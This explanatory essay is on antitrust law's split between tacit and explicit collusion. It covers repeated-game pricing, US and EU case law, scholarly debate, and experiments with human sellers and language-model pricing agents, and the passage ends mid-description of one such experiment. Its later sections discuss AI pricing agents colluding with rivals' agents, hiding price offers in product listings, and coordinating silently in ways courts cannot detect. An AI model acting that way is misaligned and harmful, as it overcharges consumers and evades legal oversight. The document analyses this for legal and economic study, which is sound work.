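# Tacit and explicit collusion among AI agents that communicate in natural language

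## How competition law separates tacit coordination from agreement

Collusion is conduct that keeps competing sellers' prices above the level competition would produce. Economists and lawyers call it explicit when the sellers reach an agreement by communicating, as when the managers of two cement firms meet and settle next year's price. They call it tacit when the sellers make no agreement, but each watches the others' prices, works out how they would respond to a price cut, and keeps its own price high. American judges also call tacit collusion conscious parallelism. Customers may pay the same inflated price in both cases, but in the United States and the European Union explicit collusion is illegal, while tacit collusion on its own is not.

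Courts developed the distinction between tacit coordination and agreement for human managers. Firms can now leave pricing to software agents built on language models, which can write to one another as easily as they can set a price, and it is not obvious which category their conduct falls into. Explaining why requires a little economics, to show where the law draws the line and what purpose it serves.

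### Two sellers and a price of 20

Two sellers offer an identical product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to supply. In every period, 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no more than 20. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly between the sellers. Each seller can see the other's price.

If the sellers compete only once, the price ends up at 10. At any higher shared price, either seller could cut its price by a penny and serve all 100 customers instead of 50. So 10 is the competitive price here, and any higher price is supracompetitive, meaning above the price that would result if each firm tried to maximize its own profit in a single round of competition.

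Undercutting becomes less profitable when the sellers compete repeatedly. If both charge 20, each sells 50 units at a margin of 10 and earns 500 per period. A seller that undercuts slightly sells 100 units and earns almost 1,000 in that period, but its rival then drops its price to 10 permanently, and neither earns anything again. This threat is credible because a seller that expects its rival to keep charging 10 can do no better than charge 10 itself, since it would sell nothing at a higher price and lose money at a lower one.

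Whether undercutting pays therefore depends on how much a seller cares about later profits. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that it puts today on the profit of the next period: at δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. Staying at 20 is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth just under 1,000. The high price holds if 500 / (1 − δ) is at least 1,000, which means δ must be at least 1/2.

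That threshold is low. A firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 if its rival takes a year to respond to a price cut, and of more than 0.999 if the rival responds within a day. The threshold rises with the number of sellers. If ten sellers shared the same 1,000, each would earn 100, and the same calculation would require a δ of at least 0.9. The threshold also rises if retaliation is mild. If the price war between two sellers lasts only two periods, after which both go back to 20, δ must be at least about 0.62. But two sellers who check each other's prices every day have a δ well above all of these thresholds.

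Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, sets out the same reasoning in words and concludes, awkwardly for the law, that an agreement gives a cartel nothing more to hold it together. A seller compares the gain from a price cut with the profit it would lose to retaliation, and this comparison is the same whether or not the sellers ever spoke. Because competition law makes cartel agreements void, the members cannot sue one another for cheating and must rely on the threat of a price war, as would two filling stations that had only ever read each other's signs.

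What, then, can talking add? The example gives an answer if one runs it again at other prices.

| Shared price | Each seller's profit per period | Profit from undercutting once (just under) | Value of staying if δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The threshold never moves. At a shared price p each seller earns 50(p − 10) per period and an undercutter earns almost 100(p − 10), so the price holds if

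50(p − 10) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100(p − 10).

The margin p − 10 cancels, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2 for every shared price above 10 and up to 20. That range contains a thousand prices in whole cents, and sellers patient enough to sustain one of them can sustain any of them. They can also keep charging the competitive price of 10, since neither gains by changing its price unilaterally. Incentives therefore explain why a high price lasts once both sellers expect it, but not which price they come to expect.

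Moving to 20 is risky for the seller that goes first, even if both sellers see that 20 is best for both. Suppose they have been charging 12 and one raises its price to 20. If its rival stays at 12, the first seller sells nothing and gives up its profit of 100 for that period. If the rival follows, each earns 400 more in every later period. The move is therefore attractive only to a seller that expects its rival to follow. Sellers in so simple an example might still make the move, but real sellers face more obstacles. They often have different costs and so prefer different prices, and they may not know the most that customers will pay. Where prices are hard to observe, Kaplow notes, a seller may not be able to tell a rival's secret discount from weak demand, and price wars can break out even though nobody cheated.

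All of this is strategic uncertainty, meaning that a firm does not know what its rivals will do next, and a message can remove much of it. Suppose one seller writes to the other that it will charge 20 from Monday for as long as the other does the same. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. The sender can still undercut on Tuesday, and only the prospect of a price war restrains it. But the message picks out one price from the thousand and gives each seller a reason to expect the other to charge it.

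### Parallel prices in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read these three terms as a single requirement of agreement, as Page explains in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017). Sellers who have no agreement among themselves do not violate Section 1, no matter how high their prices are.

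The U.S. Supreme Court settled the legal status of parallel conduct in three cases, none of which concerned an ordinary price cartel. The plaintiff in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) ran a suburban cinema near Baltimore and accused film producers and distributors of conspiring to keep first-run films for downtown theatres. It had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Court said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of agreement or as an offence in itself, though a jury may weigh it as circumstantial evidence.

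The standard definition of tacit collusion comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker, claimed that Brown & Williamson had sold generic cigarettes below cost to push Liggett into raising its own generic prices. The Court rejected the claim for lack of evidence. In its opinion, it described how firms in a concentrated market might recognise their shared interests and their dependence on one another's decisions, and so set prices at a profit-maximising level above the competitive one. It called this process "not in itself unlawful". The two sellers at 20 fit this description.

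In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to the opening stage of a lawsuit. Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional telephone companies had all obstructed new entrants and stayed out of one another's territories. The Court held that a complaint must fail if it describes parallel conduct and merely asserts a conspiracy, because firms that respond separately to the same market may well behave alike. The plaintiff must allege facts that suggest a preceding agreement. Both sides agreed that it would be enough, for example, to allege that several competitors made complex and historically unprecedented changes to their pricing structure at the very same time and for no other discernible reason. A plaintiff who gets past this stage must later present evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

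Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". Page cites a list that a federal appeals court gave in a 2004 case about flat glass: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. Each of the two sellers has a motive, since it earns 500 per period at the high price and nothing in a price war. Each also passes up almost 1,000 today by not undercutting, which looks like conduct against its own interest. But both facts are equally true of sellers who have never communicated. Page objects to most plus factors on the same grounds, because they identify markets in which sellers could coordinate, and coordination without agreement is lawful. Proof of agreement therefore depends on the third factor, evidence that the defendants assured one another that they would act alike, or settled on a shared plan in some other way. A court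 can infer such assurances from circumstantial evidence, without a record of any meeting, conversation or document.

One piece of vocabulary causes endless trouble here. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Twombly*, the crucial question is whether the conduct stems from independent decision or from an agreement, "tacit or express". Tacit agreement is therefore unlawful while tacit collusion is lawful. Page tries to make sense of this by sorting parallel conduct into four categories, which the two sellers can illustrate:

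- *Independent conduct.* The cost of a unit rises to 12, and two competing sellers both move from 10 to 12.
- *Interdependent conduct.* Each seller stays at 20 only because it expects the other to stay there. This is tacit collusion.
- *Tacit agreement.* One seller tells the other that it will charge 20 from Monday. The other says nothing, and on Monday it charges 20.
- *Express agreement.* The other seller writes back to accept.

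Page's tacit agreement is a form of explicit collusion despite its name, because it begins with a communication and the rival then accepts by conduct instead of words. Not all judges recognise this category. One federal district judge found it curious that the phrase "tacit agreement" had appeared in *Twombly*, because she considered such an agreement among a few sellers to be merely conscious parallelism. In a case against filling stations on Martha's Vineyard, a federal appeals court instead insisted that tacit agreements are agreements under the Sherman Act, although it found the evidence consistent with lawful parallel pricing.

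### The European concerted practice

Article 101 of the EU Treaty is broader than Section 1 because it prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements between firms and decisions by their associations. The leading judgment on parallel prices is the European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), known as *Wood Pulp II*. The court described a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an actual agreement but "knowingly substitutes for the risks of competition practical cooperation". It requires each firm to decide its market policy for itself, but allows the firm to "adapt intelligently" to what its competitors do and what it expects them to do. A seller that leaves its price at 20 because it foresees a price war is adapting in this way.

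The facts of the case show how much that permission covers. In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces the competition rules, found that forty wood pulp producers and three of their trade associations had concerted on prices, and it fined most of them. The producers announced each quarter's prices before the quarter began, and for years at a stretch many of them announced identical prices at nearly the same time.

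The Commission argued that the announcements were themselves an infringement, because they let each producer learn its competitors' prices in time to match them. The European Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that the producers made the announcements to their customers and that announcing a price does not lessen a producer's uncertainty about what the others will do.

The other possibility was that the parallel announcements proved some earlier, hidden concertation. The judges held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation for it. They appointed experts, who found another explanation. Paper makers had asked for advance prices after the Second World War because pulp made up between 50 and 75 per cent of the cost of paper and they needed to plan. News of a price spread within days or hours, since buyers told their suppliers what others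 were charging, agents worked for several producers at once, and the trade press was lively. No producer wanted to raise its price alone and lose its customers, or to cut it and see everyone follow. The experts thought the normal working of such a market was a more plausible cause of the uniform prices than concertation. Under the judges' test, even an equally plausible alternative would defeat the inference.

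The Commission also had telexes and other documents about contacts between some producers. The judges excluded them because the identity of the participants is an element of the infringement, and the Commission could not specify which producers had concerted with which others, and when.

### Why courts look for communication

On both sides of the Atlantic, sellers may lawfully reach a high price by watching one another. In practice, evidence that they communicated is usually what distinguishes an unlawful agreement from this lawful conduct. Neither statute mentions communication, and courts came to rely on it largely because of their own limitations.

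One reason for the distinction is the difficulty of finding a remedy for tacit coordination. Page reports that judges regard interdependent pricing as harmful but doubt that they can forbid it without doing more harm than good. To order the two sellers to stop, a court would have to tell each of them to set its price as though it did not know that a cut would bring retaliation, which a firm can hardly do. Otherwise, the court would have to name a price, which would make it a price regulator. An order not to discuss prices with a competitor avoids both problems.

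Collusion is also hard to prove from prices alone. Two sellers in fierce competition charge the same price too (10 in the example). An outsider who sees only that the prices match cannot tell competition from collusion without knowing the costs, and a court that punished matching prices would often punish competition. A private message between rivals about future prices is easier to interpret because it is an event separate from the pricing, with a date and participants, and it seldom benefits customers.

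Finally, judges have doubted that sellers can achieve much without communicating. In *Brooke Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the signals tacit colluders rely on uncertain, ambiguous, easy to misread and an imprecise way to secure cooperation, especially when market conditions change. The Court was discussing a scheme to recover losses from below-cost pricing, which is harder than maintaining an existing price. Still, if the remark holds more generally, a rule against communicating prevents much of the harm, and the tacit collusion it misses is tolerable. That reasoning depends on the abilities of the people who set prices, and it could fail when AI agents set them instead. Kaplow thinks this approach is mistaken even for people, because the harm depends on how high prices go and for how long, however the sellers raised them.

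### Pricing agents and their three routes to a rival

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices or bids. If the agent is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, the firm writes its instructions in ordinary language, for instance to earn as much as possible over the coming year. Other software gives the model costs, recent sales and competitors' prices. The model typically writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then a price, which the software posts. The agent can message a rival's agent by e-mail or through a marketplace's chat function, much as a manager would. It can also act in public, by raising its price for an hour to see who follows or by wording a product listing with competitors in mind. Its policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into a price, may also be readable. If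 the rival's agent can inspect the instructions, or runs on the same model and can predict what that model will do with them, it may be able to work out how the first agent would respond to a price cut from 20 to 19 before either has sent a message or changed a price.

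## Whether communication is the right test for an agreement

### The cases in dispute

Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, makes the most thorough attack on the communication test. Kaplow's *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing* (2015), a note for a hearing at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, first sets aside the cases on which everyone agrees. Sellers who compete are innocent, and sellers caught settling prices in a hotel room are guilty. The dispute is about cases with strong evidence that rivals coordinated to raise prices but no direct evidence that they talked.

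A court could treat such a case in three ways. It could always find for the sellers. It could hold them liable whenever the evidence of coordinated high prices is strong enough, which Kaplow calls the direct approach. Or it could hold them liable only if it can infer that they used a prohibited kind of communication, even though nobody observed it. Kaplow calls this rule a communications-based prohibition and says most commentators defend it.

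His argument against it has three premises: economists explain tacit and explicit collusion in the same way, nobody has defined communication in a way that includes conversations but excludes price signs, and the harm to customers does not depend on how the sellers coordinated. He concludes that the rule spares sellers in the markets where collusion is easiest.

### One theory for two kinds of collusion

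The two sellers at 20 illustrate the first premise, since the threat of a price war restrains them equally whether or not they have spoken. Economists analyse both situations with the theory of repeated games in which players cannot make binding promises. Kaplow explains that they use this theory to work out which prices sellers can sustain and with what threats, and that how the sellers reach an understanding is irrelevant to this analysis.

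This correctly explains what holds a price up, but it doesn't explain how sellers come to expect one particular price, which is what a message helped the two sellers do. Some theorists think communication also matters after collusion has begun. In a 1998 article that Page quotes, Kandori and Matsushima studied repeated games in which each player has only private information about what the others did, and concluded that communication is an important way to clear up confusion during collusion. For instance, a seller that loses customers could ask its rival about a suspected discount before starting a price war. Page also cites experiments in which people coordinated better once they could send messages.

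So the premise holds for the threats that keep a price stable, but not for choosing a price or restoring it after a misunderstanding. How much this weakens Kaplow's case depends on how often sellers can do these two things without communicating, which may differ between people and software.

### Price signs and conversations

Two filling stations stand on opposite corners, and each owner watches the other's price sign. One station raises its price, the other follows, and both prices stay up. Kaplow observes that the signs are a rather precise form of communication, although almost no lawyer would call the result an agreement. But every lawyer would call it an agreement if the two owners met in a bar and told each other exactly what the signs convey. Competitors who announce their pricing plans at a series of press conferences are also communicating, and most lawyers do not think that they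 have agreed to anything. Secrecy cannot be the test either, because rivals could then escape liability by negotiating in public.

The phrases that courts use to define agreement do not help to separate explicit from tacit collusion. Judges speak of a meeting of the minds, or of a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and two owners who follow each other's signs arguably have both. Suppose that a firm's internal papers call its competitors "friends" and record an "understanding" that nobody will undercut. These papers prove that the firms share an understanding but not how they reached it, which is the decisive fact under a communications-based rule. Kaplow notes that lawyers nonetheless often treat such papers as conclusive proof of an explicit agreement. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Meaning of Horizontal Agreements in Competition Law*, makes the broader complaint that the usual accounts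 of agreement are hard to turn into a workable test and have little to do with modern economic theory about markets with few sellers.

Page answers by asking who benefits from the communication. He accepts that posted prices communicate too, so his answer does not defend communication itself as the test. Drivers learn what petrol costs from the sign, but they learn nothing from the conversation in the bar, even if the owners use the same numbers. On this view, a private statement about future prices is strong evidence of agreement, and a public statement of today's price is no evidence.

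A court can apply that distinction, but in doing so it concedes much of Kaplow's point, because communication occurs both at the roadside and in the bar, and the two differ in their value to customers. Public announcements of future prices remain hard to classify, because the same announcement can help customers plan and competitors coordinate. The wood pulp producers' quarterly price announcements did the first and might have done the second.

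### Markets where nobody needs to talk

The third premise is easier to accept. When two sellers charge 20 for something that would sell for 10 under competition, their 100 customers together overpay by 1,000 each period, whether or not the sellers have met.

Page describes two cases from the American steel industry of the early twentieth century. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, organised dinners at which competing producers took turns to state the prices they intended to charge. They made no promises, but they kept to those prices until they told one another of a change. In 1915 a federal district court held that this was equivalent to an agreement. Makers of steel rails kept their price at $28 for years without such meetings, because each followed the established price to avoid another ruinous price war. Page classes the rail makers' conduct as lawful tacit collusion, although the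 distinction made no difference to a railway company that paid $28.

Even so, besides the harm from successful collusion, a lawmaker must consider how often each method succeeds and what else a ban would prevent. *A Knowledge Theory of Tacit Agreement* (Zheng, 2019) describes the position of Robert Bork, an influential antitrust scholar who doubted that coordination without explicit collusion was common or successful. Sellers have to settle on terms and detect cheating, and he thought they could seldom do so without talking. If he was right, a ban on talking would prevent most of the harm. Kaplow admits that economists know little about how sellers coordinate, so existing evidence can't settle the matter.

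Kaplow's conclusion depends on what he calls a paradox of proof. Suppose a court has the same evidence of coordinated high prices in three markets, perhaps a sudden price war after years of calm. The markets differ only in how easily sellers can coordinate. The percentages in this table are invented to show the reasoning.

| Market | Chance that the sellers coordinated | Chance that they talked, if they coordinated | Chance that they coordinated by talking |
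|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty sellers, secret discounts | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Eight sellers, partly visible prices | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Two sellers, posted prices | 95% | 20% | 19% |

Suppose the court imposes liability when the relevant chance is above 50 per cent. Under the direct approach, it uses the first column of percentages and holds both the eight sellers and the two sellers liable. Under the communications-based rule, it uses the last column and holds only the eight liable. The two sellers escape liability because collusion was so easy for them that they probably had no need to talk. They are also the sellers most likely to have overcharged and the ones the court is least likely to punish by mistake, so Kaplow thinks the rule gets things backwards.

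Page reports that the defendant filling stations on Martha's Vineyard argued that their isolation, small number and visible prices allowed them to cooperate on price without secret meetings, and won. In *City of Tuscaloosa v. Harcros Chemicals* (1998), a federal appeals court drew the reverse inference, treating the difficulty of coordinating as evidence that the firms had communicated. The court accepted that the firms, which supplied municipalities under contract, could have raised prices lawfully by following a leader. But they had also kept the same contracts year after year, which the court thought extremely unlikely unless they were communicating.

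Kaplow acknowledges that the paradox shrinks or disappears under other assumptions. If even two sellers with posted prices nearly always needed to talk, the 20 per cent in the table would rise to 90 or more, and both rules would catch them. But then there would be hardly any silent collusion for the law to tolerate, and little reason to ask separately whether sellers had talked. Pricing agents that coordinated more easily than human managers would have the opposite effect, because it would be less likely that anyone had needed to talk, and more markets with inflated prices would escape the rule that requires communication.

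### Turner's objection and Posner's answer

Donald Turner, a law professor, published the classic case for tolerating tacit collusion in 1962, long before Kaplow's attack. He accepted that the word "agreement" could cover it, since people can show agreement through actions as well as words, but he objected to treating tacit collusion as an offence.

Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains Turner's reasoning with two markets. In a market of a hundred equal sellers, one that cuts its price and doubles its sales takes about 1 per cent of each rival's sales. In a market of three, the same move takes half of each rival's sales, so the rivals are bound to respond. In both markets the seller looks for the most profitable price given the facts, which in the smaller market include its rivals' reactions. Turner thought one could describe this as an individual decision just as well as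 an agreement. He also doubted that courts had any remedy, because an order to disregard rivals' reactions would require a seller to act irrationally.

Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, answered in 1969 that a small number of sellers makes collusion possible but not inevitable. In Zheng's account, a colluding seller deliberately holds back output that it could sell for more than it costs to produce, and the group has to spend effort on coordination and enforcement. A penalty can change these choices. Posner compared a colluding seller to a person who advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without a word. Similarly, a seller makes an offer by restricting its output, and its rivals accept by restricting theirs. If the economic evidence showed collusion, Posner saw no reason to ask whether it was explicit or tacit.

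Kaplow answers the point about irrationality in a similar way. The law punishes fraud and pollution even when they are profitable, in order to make them unprofitable. Suppose the authorities detect the two sellers' collusion in one period out of ten, on average, and fine each seller 6,000. The expected fine is 600 per period, more than the 500 that each seller earns at a price of 20. Both would then do better to compete, without a judge having to tell them to ignore each other. Another common objection is that a monopolist may lawfully charge a high price, so a group of sellers should be free to do the same. Kaplow replies that this reasoning would legalise ordinary cartels too.

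Even with fines, a court using the direct approach must decide that 20 is higher than the price would have been without coordination before it can find the sellers liable. That other price may not be 10, because, as Kaplow notes, sellers who cannot coordinate still charge more than the cost of producing another unit in some conditions. He replies that courts face the same measurement problem when they set the penalty for a conventional cartel. They do, but by then they have already established liability. In the United States an exchange of promises to fix prices is illegal even if prices never move, so a court can condemn it without estimating the competitive price. Under the direct approach, a mistaken estimate could lead a court to find a competitive seller liable.

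Posner had seen a version of this danger in his own theory. He conceded that when costs rise for every seller in a market, each will consider how the others are likely to respond before raising its price, and that this process might have elements of tacit agreement even though the increase was harmless. In a 2014 review of Kaplow's book on price fixing, which Page quotes, he went further and wrote that he had underestimated the force of Turner's doubts about a remedy. The following year, as a judge in a case about the price of text messages, he said that antitrust law prohibits express collusion but not tacit collusion.

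### Page's objective theory

In *Objective and Subjective Theories of Concerted Action*, Page defends the communication test against Kaplow. He uses "objective theory" for the view, common among courts and commentators, that unlawful concerted action requires some kind of communication. He calls Kaplow's alternative subjective because it depends on whether rivals reached a meeting of minds, not on how they reached it.

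The defence of the communication test is practical, and it holds even if tacit collusion is just as harmful as explicit collusion. A court can identify and forbid an act of communication, and a manager can avoid one while still running the business sensibly. A seller cannot help knowing that its rival will respond to a price cut, but it can stay away from a dinner where competitors discuss their prices.

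Page also expects Kaplow's standard to deter few lasting cases of coordination that present law does not already prohibit. That prediction depends on how often sellers sustain high prices without talking, so it could be true of people but not of software. Page adds that the standard seems to exempt some outcomes that rivals reached by communicating, which would give defendants new excuses.

Page's last objection is stronger, because it applies Kaplow's complaint about definitions to Kaplow's own position. The subjective standard excludes some non-competitive outcomes because they involve no meeting of minds, but these differ only slightly from others that it condemns. Page thinks that courts trying to separate them would punish innocent firms. The boundary of "meeting of minds" is therefore unclear, as is that of "communication", and a mind is harder to observe than a message. Kaplow does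 not claim to know with confidence which rule is best, and says that knowing this would require better evidence.

The practical defence still has a gap. Its reasons for punishing talk that serves only to coordinate prices would also justify punishing any other means of coordination that firms could avoid just as easily and that did customers no good. Whether firms using such means would have made an "agreement" depends on how one defines the category between express agreement and mere interdependence.

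### Three definitions of tacit agreement

Page defines a tacit agreement as interdependent conduct that rivals coordinate by communicating their competitive intentions beforehand, where those communications do not benefit other audiences, especially consumers. The communications limit each rival's uncertainty about what the others will do.

His leading example is *United States v. Foley* (1979). A group of real-estate brokers wanted to raise their commission from 6 to 7 per cent, but one of them had already tried it alone and retreated when the others did not follow. At a dinner with his competitors, a broker named Foley announced that his firm was moving to 7 per cent and that he did not care what anyone else did. According to some evidence, the others indicated they would do the same, and over the following months they began to charge the higher rate. A federal appeals court upheld their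 criminal convictions although they had made no express promises.

Zheng would probably reach the same result but objects to the reasoning. Zheng argues that conspiracy is mainly a mental offence, and that Page's test can depend on whether a communication happens to benefit third parties, which the conspirators do not control. Zheng instead defines a tacit agreement as one that rivals form through non-explicit communications, including actions, that give them constructive knowledge of one another's intent to conspire.

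Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a person because a reasonable person would have had it. The court would consider the content, timing, place and manner of the communication. It would then ask whether a reasonable person would conclude that the sender meant to convey an intent to conspire, and that the communication was reasonably likely to reach its target. The recipient's actual understanding would be irrelevant. Zheng adds that being aware of what its rivals will do does not by itself give a seller the required knowledge.

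Sethi, who writes about pricing algorithms in general, defines a tacit agreement as coordination that falls short of an express agreement but depends on a mechanism that is demonstrably inefficient and that a court can practicably remedy. This definition requires neither a conversation nor an intention. Ordinary tacit collusion stays lawful under it because the mechanism is public prices, which customers need. Sethi argues that a collusive pricing algorithm is different because a firm could replace it with one that does not punish price cuts and still have the advantages of automated pricing.

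Sethi suggests that experts could find out whether an algorithm is collusive by inspecting its code for rules that reward high prices and punish low ones, or by running it in a simulated market. Sethi describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) that shows what such a test might look like. The researchers forced one of two learning algorithms to undercut the other, which retaliated with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

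The definitions agree about simple cases and part company over software:

| Conduct | Earlier communication without benefit to consumers | Constructive knowledge of intent | Inefficient and removable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers announce a new rate at a private dinner, and all adopt it | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| Filling stations follow each other's price signs | No agreement | No agreement, unless a reasonable person would see an intent to conspire in the price changes | No agreement |
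| Two pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts without exchanging messages | No agreement | Doubtful, since it is unclear whose intent the price changes would convey | Agreement, if the firms could use a harmless substitute |

Of the three definitions, only Sethi's clearly covers the algorithms, and it is also the furthest from what courts now accept. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), which Sethi criticises, a federal appeals court treated competitors' use of the same price-recommendation service as mere conscious parallelism, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

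The definition is also easier to apply to some software than to others. If a programmer has written a rule for matching a rival's price, an expert can find the rule and a court can order the firm to delete it. A pricing agent built on a language model may have no such rule. Its response to a price cut can depend on the wording of its instructions and on the market history it is given, so investigators would have to test it under many conditions. Even if they found a tendency to retaliate, the firm might have no separate part to remove.

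### What could break down for AI agents

All of these arguments depend on being able to say what a communication is and who made it. AI agents may communicate in very different ways from us, so the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for them. This claim is plausible but ambiguous. It could mean that the concept of agreement no longer applies, that agreement can no longer be proved, or that the reason for tolerating tacit collusion no longer holds. Any of these could happen without the others, and they call for different responses.

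The concept of agreement fails if a person who knew every fact about two agents still could not say whether they had agreed or had merely adapted to each other. Suppose the two sellers' agents run on the same language model and receive the same market data. Each works out that the other will reason as it does, and both choose a price of 20 in the first period. They have exchanged no messages and have not responded to each other's earlier prices, so the case does not fit the usual picture of either explicit or tacit collusion. More evidence would not help, and lawmakers would need a new category or a better definition. But Kaplow's filling stations show that the concept was already unclear for people, so an example involving AI agents supports this reading only if it is hard to classify for some further reason.

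In a failure of proof, the agents either made an agreement or did not, but a court cannot find out which. One agent might hide an offer in an ordinary product description, or the two might exchange so many messages that nobody could tell which messages affected the price. The kind of inference that the court drew in *Tuscaloosa* would also become weaker, because an intricate pattern of bids is not good evidence that agents communicated if they can maintain it without communicating. Better evidence, such as message logs, copies of each agent's instructions and controlled tests, could address these problems without changing the definition of agreement. Software may even make proof easier in some cases, since investigators can rerun an agent under different conditions, which they cannot do with a manager.

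The reasons for tolerating collusion without communication may not apply to AI agents, even if the concept of agreement is sound and proof is not a problem. Suppose that the records are complete and everyone agrees that two agents reached a price of 20 only by watching each other's prices. Courts have tolerated such conduct in people because they thought it unreliable, because a sensible seller could hardly avoid it, and because every available remedy would do more harm than good. These grounds are much weaker if agents can do it reliably and their owners could easily have chosen or instructed them differently. The response would then be to hold firms liable even when their agents exchanged no messages. Kaplow favours this for people, and Sethi argues that the Sherman Act, correctly read, already allows it for algorithms. The case for such liability is stronger if silent agents can keep prices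 almost as high as agents that exchange messages, because banning messages would then do little for customers.

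## How much talking changes prices, among people and among language models

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Brooke Group*, and Robert Bork doubted that sellers could raise prices much without talking. Researchers can test this by setting up small markets whose competitive price they know, letting sellers talk in some markets but not in others, and comparing the prices.

Two results matter here: how far sellers raise prices above the competitive level without talking, which the law tolerates, and how much further they raise them by talking, which is the most a ban on talking can prevent.

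### People with and without a chat window

In *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, Andres and Bruttel (2024) cite experiments going back to 1967, including one by Fonseca and Normann (2012), as evidence that communication helps human sellers collude, especially when they can write freely. They ran their own experiment at the University of Potsdam to find out which part of the conversation has this effect.

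In one experiment, 453 people formed 151 markets, each with two sellers and a third person who played the competition authority. Supplying the product cost nothing, and customers bought ten units per round from the cheaper seller at any whole-number price up to 10. Two sellers who compete in a single round end up at a price of 1 (or 0), and at 1 each earns 5. At a price of 10 each earns 50, but a seller who undercuts to 9 earns 90. The sellers played ten rounds in silence, stated whether they wanted to talk about prices, and then played ten more rounds.

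In some of Andres and Bruttel's markets, a five-minute chat opened only if both sellers had asked for it, and opening it counted as forming a cartel. In others, the chat opened regardless, and a cartel existed only if the sellers agreed on prices and then kept to the agreement. In either case, a cartel risked a fine of 20, with a one-in-ten chance of investigation each round. They also varied whether each seller could see if the other had asked to chat. The table gives the average price in the last ten rounds.

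| | Sellers saw each other's answer | Sellers did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both wanted to talk; chat opened because they agreed | 9.41 | 7.84 |
| Both wanted to talk; chat would have opened anyway | 8.84 | 7.47 |
| At least one declined; chat opened anyway | 5.24 | 7.28 |
| At least one declined; no chat | 5.54 | 5.80 |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's premise, because pairs who never exchanged a word charged between 5 and 6 on average, about halfway from the competitive price to the most profitable one. Prices varied widely between markets, so some of these pairs did much better than others. Still, two people who can see each other's prices evidently don't need to talk to charge well above 1.

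Talking raised prices further, and part of the effect seems to come from the willingness to talk. When both sellers wanted to talk and the chat opened, those who saw each other's answer charged 8.84, compared with 7.47 for those who did not. That comparison rests on only 17 markets and is statistically weak. The evidence on refusals is stronger. When at least one seller had declined to talk but the chat opened anyway, prices averaged 5.24 if the sellers could see the refusal and 7.28 if they could not. Five pairs who knew of a refusal still discussed prices explicitly, and their prices averaged only 4.97. A visible refusal therefore cancelled the effect of the conversation. Andres and Bruttel describe how European courts spare a firm that publicly distances itself from an agreement, and this result gives that practice some economic support.

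They also used software to sort the chats by vocabulary. The explicit chats contained numbers and words such as "agreement" and "profit". The indirect ones had vaguer words like "high" and many smileys, but no numbers. Averaged over all the treatments, prices were about 8.4 after explicit chats, 6.2 after indirect ones and 5.6 where nobody chatted. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the sellers rather than what they wrote, because they chose how explicit to be. But the threat of punishment influenced that choice. All 14 chats were explicit when opening the chat window was itself the offence, compared with 25 out of 60 when the offence depended on what the sellers wrote and did.

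The communication test is therefore useful when sellers are human. A rule against explicit agreements led many people to talk vaguely instead, which hardly raised prices, though the rule did not bring prices back to the competitive level.

Andres and Bruttel explain the effect of talk with a model that Kreps and colleagues published in 1982. In it, a seller thinks its rival may be playing tit-for-tat, which means starting with the high price and then copying the other seller's last move. With ten rounds left and the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile if the seller thinks the chance of a tit-for-tat rival is at least 63 per cent. A clear proposal raises that estimate and a refusal to talk lowers it, although neither changes anyone's profit at any price. This doubt about the rival is the strategic uncertainty that a message removed for the two sellers at 20.

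### Language models that see only prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the best-known pricing experiment without a communication channel. They have extended it several times, most recently in August 2026. Two pricing agents sell similar but not identical products for 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

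units at prices p₁ and p₂. A cheaper seller takes some of its rival's customers but not all of them, and the 1 at the end of the formula stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller earns about 22 per period. Their joint profit is highest at 1.92, where each earns about 34. If one seller is charging 1.92, the formula implies that the other's best one-period reply is about 1.66, which raises its own profit to about 41 and cuts its rival's to about 20.

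Each period, the software gave each agent's model its unit cost, an upper limit on the price, and up to 100 periods of market history. The history showed both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The model also received its two notes from the previous period, one on plans and one on insights. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated the notes and named a price. The instructions did not include the demand formula or the fact that the competitor was also a program. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 because, of the five models they tried as a lone seller, it was the only one that found the monopoly price in every run.

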